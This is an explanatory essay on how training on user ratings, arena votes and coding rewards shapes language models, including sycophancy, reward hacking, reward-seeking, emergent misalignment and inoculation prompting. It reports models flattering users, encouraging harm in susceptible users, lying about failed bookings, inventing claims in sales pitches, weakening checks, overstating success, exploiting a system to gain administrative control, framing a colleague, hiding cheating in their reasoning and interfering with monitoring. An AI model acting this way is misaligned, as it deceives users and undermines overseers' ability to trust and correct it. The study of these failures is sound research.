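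$$\text{honest} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w,$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The honest reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66, when ratings have a 20% weight, but lower, by 0.64 to 0.72, when they have 40%. The totals are equal when $0.2 = 0.7w$, where $w$ is the weight on ratings, so $w$ is about 29%.

Reinforcement learning does not just pick the winner, though. Under the RLHF objective, with its charge $\beta$ for straying from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the flattering reply by

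$$e^{(\text{flattering} - \text{honest})/\beta}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that $\beta$ is 0.05 and that the starting policy gives the two replies equally often.

| Weight on ratings | Honest total | Flattering total | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 23% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 83% |

At a weight of 20%, the honest reply still has the higher total score, but flattery has grown from 2% to 23% of replies. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss that increase.

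The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass their tests separately can still fail when combined. Suppose two new signals each favour flattery as strongly as the ratings do, and each takes 20% of the weight from the main signal. With either one alone, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering answer 0.66, so a developer who tested the signals one at a time would approve both. With both in place, the main signal keeps only 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64.

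### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-deployment evaluations specifically tracked it. The company released the update because the users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

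The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it compares in such tests, and it had just rewarded the model for the same kind of feedback. The test partly measured the proxy again, so it was not a held-out measure. The testers' impressions were closer to a held-out measure because nobody had trained the model to improve them.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may well feel vaguely uneasy about harmless updates too, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often such doubts had been right.

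After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial with volunteers and announce even subtle updates.

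In its first explanation, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than a quick thumbs-up, but it still measures what users like. A choice of personalities lets users get less flattery or more, depending on their taste.

Some people apparently wanted the agreeable model back. A commenter on Newgas's page on the forum LessWrong, discussing the later launch of GPT-5, wrote that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and then received many complaints asking for the old model back. The commenter also blamed a botched launch that left users with tighter limits and weaker models, so the complaints are poor evidence of how much people missed the flattery.

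### Training on simulated ratings

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts do not show what effect the ratings had on their own. A few months earlier, Williams and colleagues had optimised models for simulated ratings alone, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because users normally rate an answer without comparing it with another answer to the same prompt. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, trained it on the especially well-rated ones as good examples and the especially badly rated ones as bad examples, and started the next round with the new model.

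The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Another copy of it gave most of the users' ratings, and GPT-4o-mini gave the rest. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations and fell into four groups:

- **Therapy.** Users described an urge they were struggling with, such as a temptation to use drugs.
- **Bookings.** Users asked for a ticket or a reservation, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see.
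- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their own opinions.

When every simulated user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all conversations other than the advice ones. The trained model encouraged violence, theft and drug use, agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. When a booking failed, it learned to claim success, to continue as though it had never tried, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

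Most people with a drug problem would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging it, so the researchers also ran the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. Background notes implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving properly with the rest. This happened even when the notes did not mention gullibility, so the model could evidently use other clues.

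Another invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users rate an encouraging reply 0.9 and a frank one 0.4, while the other 98% rate them 0.2 and 0.8. If the model had to treat everyone alike, it would do best to be frank, averaging 0.79 against 0.21 for encouragement. If it can tell the two groups apart, it does best to encourage the 2% and be frank with the rest, which raises its average to 0.80. Each conversation with a susceptible user pushes training strongly towards encouraging such users, but the overall rating rises by only 0.01. A company running an A/B test would either miss the change or count it as an improvement.

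The models trained on ratings also often scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The benchmark prompts probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. The first was to add safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but made the model look better on the benchmarks. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

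The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they are weak evidence of anything like an intention to manipulate.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

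A thumbs-up comes from one user at a time, whereas sellers, candidates and publishers compete for whole audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three such contests, in which they wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Unlike the earlier tweet experiment, in which a fixed model revised its own text, this training changed the models' weights.

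The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other method, called *text feedback*, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model's instructions told it to be truthful, and GPT-4o then checked its messages for problems such as false claims.

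The table gives the results for text feedback. The second column shows the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Extra wins | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
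| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it gave the number of deaths as 80, while the article had reported at least 78. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased on average.

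The clearest increase is Qwen's on social media, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. Others are much less certain. Llama's false sales claims rose by 14%, but that is only three or four more pitches. The researchers repeated GPT-4o's check three times, and in two of the repeats the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The repeats measure how consistent the grader is, but not how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

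Success and deception are also less closely linked than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. On social media, Llama won more readers while making fewer false claims. Qwen made more false claims in its sales pitches but won hardly any more customers.

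El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, instead of biographies. The gains in win rate persisted, and misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average and populism in elections by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

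Simulated users limit the two experiments in different ways. Williams and colleagues instructed theirs to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does with such ratings but not how many real people would give them. They argue that a small minority would be enough to cause the effect, but their 2% is a share of users in therapy conversations about harmful urges, not of everyone who uses a chatbot. They found little sign of the effect weakening at smaller shares, though a real service would mix these conversations with many others. They also call the advice conversations' set-up unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful step always enjoyed it.

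El and Zou did not tell their simulated audience to reward falsehoods, which makes the increases they found more surprising. But a simulated customer sees only the pitch, never receives the watch case and cannot look up what it is made of. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice and penalise invented details. Language models both wrote and judged the messages, so the audience may also have preferred some because their style resembled its own.

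A test with real people supports part of El and Zou's result. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation, so the training made the pitches more persuasive to people. However, the participants did not buy anything, so the test measured the same kind of first impression as the simulation and could not show whether customers would later regret a purchase.

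Both experiments used small models that are now old. Williams and colleagues found the same behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it is probably not a quirk of one model, but this is weak evidence of how much harm the same ratings would do to a much larger model with better safety training.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which also links a reward model's scores to people's choices. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

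Voters and developers form a loop. A developer can submit several versions of a model before release, see which one voters prefer, and publish that one. It also receives prompts from the contests and can train the next version on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests among 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

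This is best-of-$n$ with whole models in place of answers, so it selects partly for what voters like and partly for luck. Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena, the organisation that runs the site, about how much luck adds. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to give the simulated models. By Arena's own analysis, a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points once the winner has 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

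Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. In November 2026, a model with about 4,000 votes had a margin of error of 10 points either way, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 5 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would then score about 11 points too high on average. On Arena's chess-style scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. The effect is small, but the top two models in that week's ranking were only 4 points apart.

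Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from this noise until enough new votes arrive.

New votes correct for luck, but not for preferences that voters share, such as a liking for confident or flattering answers. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Its argument holds if the best model is the one voters like most.

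Developers can also tune a model for these voters. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged after criticism from users that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimised specifically for the leaderboard. The version without this tuning ranked much lower. This shows how far tuning can move the votes, but not whether the tuned version was worse at other work.

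Singh and colleagues tested how useful data from the site is by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena contests. They evaluated each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
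| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge, measured by MMLU, did not improve. Arena points out that a language model judged these contests, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, since a model could become much better at conversation without learning new facts. The result supports the claim that the gains were specific to Arena-style prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the model became worse at anything.

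Both sides have a commercial interest. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena (2026), as the organisation then called itself, says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. It earns its revenue by selling evaluations to businesses, including AI developers whose models it ranks.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to ban developers from withdrawing scores and to limit private versions to perhaps three at a time. Arena instead planned to say explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, to reduce the effect of luck. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* reports that in 2026 Arena also added a measure of factual accuracy, which extracts checkable claims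 from answers and verifies them. This makes it easier to see when voters prefer a wrong answer.

### What users notice that laboratories miss

Developers have good reasons to keep listening to users. Ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Prepared tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. OpenAI's evaluations missed the problem with GPT-4o, but it became clear within two days of ordinary use, partly through users' feedback.

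Users also change what they use a model for. OpenAI said that a year before the April update it had seen far fewer people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its work. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A test set written in 2023 would therefore underrepresent both kinds of request today.

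Feedback from volunteers also has gaps. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Users do not report failures they cannot see, such as a booking that never went through.

A company can learn from complaints without rewarding the model for avoiding them, by having staff read the conversations that got a thumbs-down and work out what went wrong. If the rating is used directly as a reward signal, the model learns to avoid a thumbs-down by whatever means work, including lying about a failed booking. Reading conversations takes far more labour, and staff who investigate only complaints will still miss users who are happy with bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious replies from the conversations used in training, because averages across all users can hide harm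 to a few.

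## How training on one score changes behaviour elsewhere

A company can catch bad advice by inspecting the conversations it trains on, but this will not reveal every effect of the training. A language model uses the same weights for every request, so an update that makes one kind of answer more likely can also change answers that nobody scored. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as training data, so a behaviour one model learns can pass to the next.

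### Shared weights and reused outputs

A small invented model shows how a habit can spread through shared weights. Suppose a chat service has a playful personality that users can switch on, and the log-odds that an answer contains a certain word are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + nz.$$

Here $z$ is 1 when the personality is on and 0 when it is off. The weight $b$ affects every answer, while $n$ affects only answers given with the personality on. Suppose the developers score only playful answers, where $z$ is 1, and reward the word when it appears. In those answers $b$ and $n$ have the same effect, so training by small steps raises both equally. If the odds of the word quadruple in playful answers, they double in ordinary ones.

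A real network shares far more weights between settings than this. Training can teach a model to behave differently in different settings, but only if the scores differ between those settings. Williams's team trained therapy models that learned to encourage only the susceptible users, because the other users rated such encouragement badly. If no score penalises the word in ordinary answers, nothing in training lowers $b$ again.

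When each new model learns to imitate a selection of the previous model's answers, a word's share of answers stays the same if the selection keeps answers with and without the word at the same rate. If it keeps answers with the word at twice the rate, the odds of the word appearing double each round, and a word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 appears in about 3% after five rounds.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

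Both routes appear in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept using mythical creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

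The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that many of them came from an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half. The figure measures how consistently the reward scored these outputs higher, not by how much, but the effect of even a small difference can build up over many updates.

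OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. In the invented model, most of the change was in $b$. The rate without the prompt had started much lower, so most mentions of goblins still appeared in Nerdy answers.

The habit could then spread because developers often fine-tune models on answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

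OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The public learned of this instruction from Wired, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

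The evidence that the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting is fairly good, because OpenAI tracked samples with and without that setting during the same training. It is less clear how the habit reached GPT-5.5. The model could have learned it from reused outputs, but its training also started before OpenAI knew what was wrong with the reward, so the reward may have affected it directly. OpenAI does not separate the two effects. Goblins were unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for a word, but no simple search would find a slight increase in unjustified confidence, which could spread in the same way.

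### Coding training that rewards shortcuts

When automatic tests determine the reward in coding training, a shortcut that passes them gets the same reward as a real fix, and each time the shortcut is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from the training of an open coding model with 80 billion parameters. The model practised on real software faults that people had already fixed. It could sometimes find the known fixes in the task environment, so the developers removed the usual traces of them. Later in training, the model found new ways to retrieve the fixes. Cutting off its internet access would have prevented this, but the model also needed the internet for legitimate work, such as reading documentation.

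The developers instead blocked a class of actions associated with retrieving answers and told the agent whenever it tried one. They trained the model with and without this block and plotted its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. Without the block, the agent learned to exploit the leak as it became more capable. With the block, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130, which the Qwen Team interpret as a new ability to work through long problems. They read records of the agent's work and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating.

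This comparison supports the claim that training itself strengthened the shortcut, but it covers only one model and one kind of leak. The curves show benchmark scores, not how often the agent cheated, and a person reading the records could miss a method nobody had thought of. Comparing results on visible and hidden tests is a further check.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models tests that no correct program can pass, found the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which uses longer coding projects, found less hacking among more capable models.

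Differences in task difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. In another benchmark that Rogero cites, as with the puzzles Roth's team used, models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes hacked on harder versions. More capable models can also carry out more elaborate shortcuts, so their hacking may become harder to detect even if it does not become more frequent.

Similar behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, searched records of people using coding agents for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work. It found a flagrant or highly consequential case in nearly 2% of the sessions. This does not show that cheating rewarded in training was the cause, because an agent could also overstate its success by mistake or by imitating human writing.

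A developer may also reinforce such behaviour without knowing it. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked their access, repaired the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found another way to use the system. Training could have strengthened this behaviour if it helped the models score well, but these events alone do not establish that it did.

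### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model trained on coding rewards can learn the wrong behaviour even if it never cheats. It may learn to do what users want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called *reward-seeking*. Both tendencies produce the same answer when the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders, where a "belief" is information that a model states and acts on as if it were true. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing the grader's preference. If they had put the preference in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised a test and chosen the answer that would look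 best. The documents never showed a model acting on the preference, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

In early trials, they described only one party's preference. Models then tended to assume that others shared it. A model that had learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might use that style because it expected users to like it too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Let $p_1$ be how often the first copy shows a behaviour that the grader prefers and the other party dislikes, and $p_2$ how often the second copy shows it after the swap. The measure is the gap between the two in log-odds:

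$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference more than the other party's. Log-odds make behaviours with different starting rates comparable, because a behaviour that already occurs 95% of the time has little room to increase in percentage points.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party, except for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

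The researchers then tested four checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at successive stages of training. All came from a reinforcement learning run that developed the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The first tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader as training continued. When the documents gave two other parties conflicting preferences, the gap between how often the checkpoints followed each party changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

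Another test, this one of honesty, required a model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, though it could then finish its coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
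|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By these figures, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Its behaviour changed more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise, even though the documents said leadership preferred the opposite. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

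Reward hacking is a way of getting a high score, while reward-seeking is a motive. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may keep skipping them whatever it believes about the grader, which would make it a reward hacker but not a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker may do honest, careful work as long as it expects a grader to check for honesty. More training examples do not necessarily correct reward-seeking, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks on them.

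Training a model to exploit tests can also shift its style towards what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. In short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had learned something broader than particular tricks, though the small effect in Kimi suggests that the breadth of what they learn varies a lot.

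The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run on short tasks, using checkpoints without the safety training a released model would have. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, since the model might not be reward-seeking or might have failed to recall the documents. But neither problem easily explains why the gap grew so much between checkpoints that had read the same documents. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing or remembering documents, but did not think this could explain the result.

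### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

So far, the behaviour that spread has resembled the behaviour that training rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic reported a more surprising result after training models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, in which cheating was possible. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt systems that monitored them and sabotage safety research.

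In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Jan Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Those models went on to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. One interpretation is that models learn from human writing that people who deceive in one way tend to deceive in others, so training a model to act like such a person in one way makes it act like one in other ways too. Training on beneficial traits relies on the hope that good behaviour spreads in the same way.

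Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the company's experiment exactly because they did not have its models or training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute using four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings.

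The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Much of it came from a scenario in which an AI trading assistant learns that its role will grow if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and can frame one. In four training runs where models had learned about cheating from documents, they framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of trials. On the other reported tests, the same models misbehaved in at most 15% of trials. Some comparison models, trained in the same way but with cheating disabled, also became slightly more prone to misconduct.

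Golechha and colleagues also found that, with a high KL penalty, one model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. It showed less misconduct beyond the cheating than the version trained without a penalty, but anyone monitoring its reasoning would have found its cheating harder to detect.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misconduct scores, averaged over ten measures that included deception and willingness to help with harmful requests, rose as the cheating began. Scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models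 trained on a version of the problems that left no way to cheat.

### What later chat training leaves behind

Developers usually also train a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant. According to Rogero, doing this with reinforcement learning from human feedback in the Anthropic experiment removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to repair models that had learned to write insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests for misalignment, which use simple questions such as how to make money quickly. But even after all 10,000 examples, misaligned answers could return when the researchers asked for answers as Python code.

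Mixing good and bad examples from the start had much the same effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to answer in code. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%.

The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*, and it would be expected if training taught the models to behave differently in conversation and in coding. The good examples were all conversations, so they put little pressure on the models to change their behaviour when a request looked like coding. A developer who tested only ordinary chat would have concluded that the repair had worked.

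### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent bad behaviour from spreading. The developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, then removes this instruction before release. In their experiment, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for wider misconduct were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

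Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works. One explanation is that a model practises disobedience when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission to cheat. A second explanation, from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is that the unusual prompt ties the bad behaviour to a context that will not occur after release.

The invented model from the start of this section illustrates the second explanation. Let $z$ now measure how closely a prompt resembles the training prompt, and suppose that the model takes a shortcut 0.1% of the time under ordinary prompts. Training continues until it takes the shortcut 99% of the time under the training prompt. If that prompt had no effect at first, the log-odds must rise by about 11.5. Half of the rise comes through $b$, so the model then takes the shortcut about 24% of the time under ordinary prompts. If the training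 prompt instead permits the shortcut, so that the model takes it 95% of the time from the outset, the log-odds need to rise by only about 1.7, and the rate under ordinary prompts ends at about 0.2%.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar split in two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. During training, the researchers added a sentence saying that the test would pass perfectly, and the models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost never did so. The remedy stopped the cheating itself in this case, whereas Jose and Stastny tested whether it stopped the cheating from leading to other misconduct.

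### Gaps in the remedy

Inoculation leaves the shortcut in the model, and a similar prompt may bring it back. In the invented model, the weight $n$ stays large after training with permission. A prompt that half resembles the training prompt ($z = 0.5$) would lead the model to take the shortcut about 32% of the time.

Dubiński and colleagues found this problem in models they had fine-tuned on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. Inoculation prevented misconduct on the standard tests in all three cases. But the inoculation prompt triggered the misconduct again, as did harmless prompts with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. An instruction meant to keep a released model honest could therefore trigger misconduct if its wording resembled the training prompt.

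The gap was smaller when the model learned from its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning, though neither closed it. The reinforcement learning that companies use usually involves both, so the gap may be smaller in practice than in most of these tests. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models, and Rogero writes that the Anthropic researchers recommend the technique as one defence among several.

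Jose and Stastny report that the UK AI Security Institute also tried inoculation in its reproduction and found no measurable benefit. On average, a prompt that invited the model to cheat led to the most misconduct. Someone replying in the comments on the post by Golechha and colleagues accepted that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much from these results. If a model shows little misconduct to begin with, an experiment has to be large to detect a remedy's effect.

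Jose and Stastny also asked whether a developer could inoculate a model before later training that the developer did not control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged and approved more of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

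The difference was clear despite the small number of runs. The four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, and the five ordinary reward hackers scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, those four would have had a 1 in 126 chance of taking the top four places. Some of the difference existed before the models learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made them more likely to interfere with monitoring. Leaving out the monitoring test did not change the conclusion.

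Training on documents can, however, change how the effects of later training spread to other behaviour. The researchers trained another copy of Llama on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After this copy had learned to cheat, it judged actions that way far more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and larger or better-written collections of documents might have a stronger effect.

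Their result is also a reason for some caution about the o3 experiment, which used the same technique to change beliefs. A model may repeat claims from its training documents without believing them very deeply. But Højmark's team measured the models' behaviour straight after training them on the documents, and did not need the new beliefs to survive further training.

### Experiments built to produce the effect

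One objection to the work on wider misconduct is that the researchers designed their experiments to find it. They told models how to cheat, either in the prompt or through documents, and chose tasks that were very hard or impossible to complete honestly. Golechha and colleagues tried several changes to increase misconduct, and usually tested each model just after its cheating had peaked. The test scenarios also offered obvious temptations, such as a colleague who could be framed. Researchers who try to produce the effect and fail are also probably less likely to publish.

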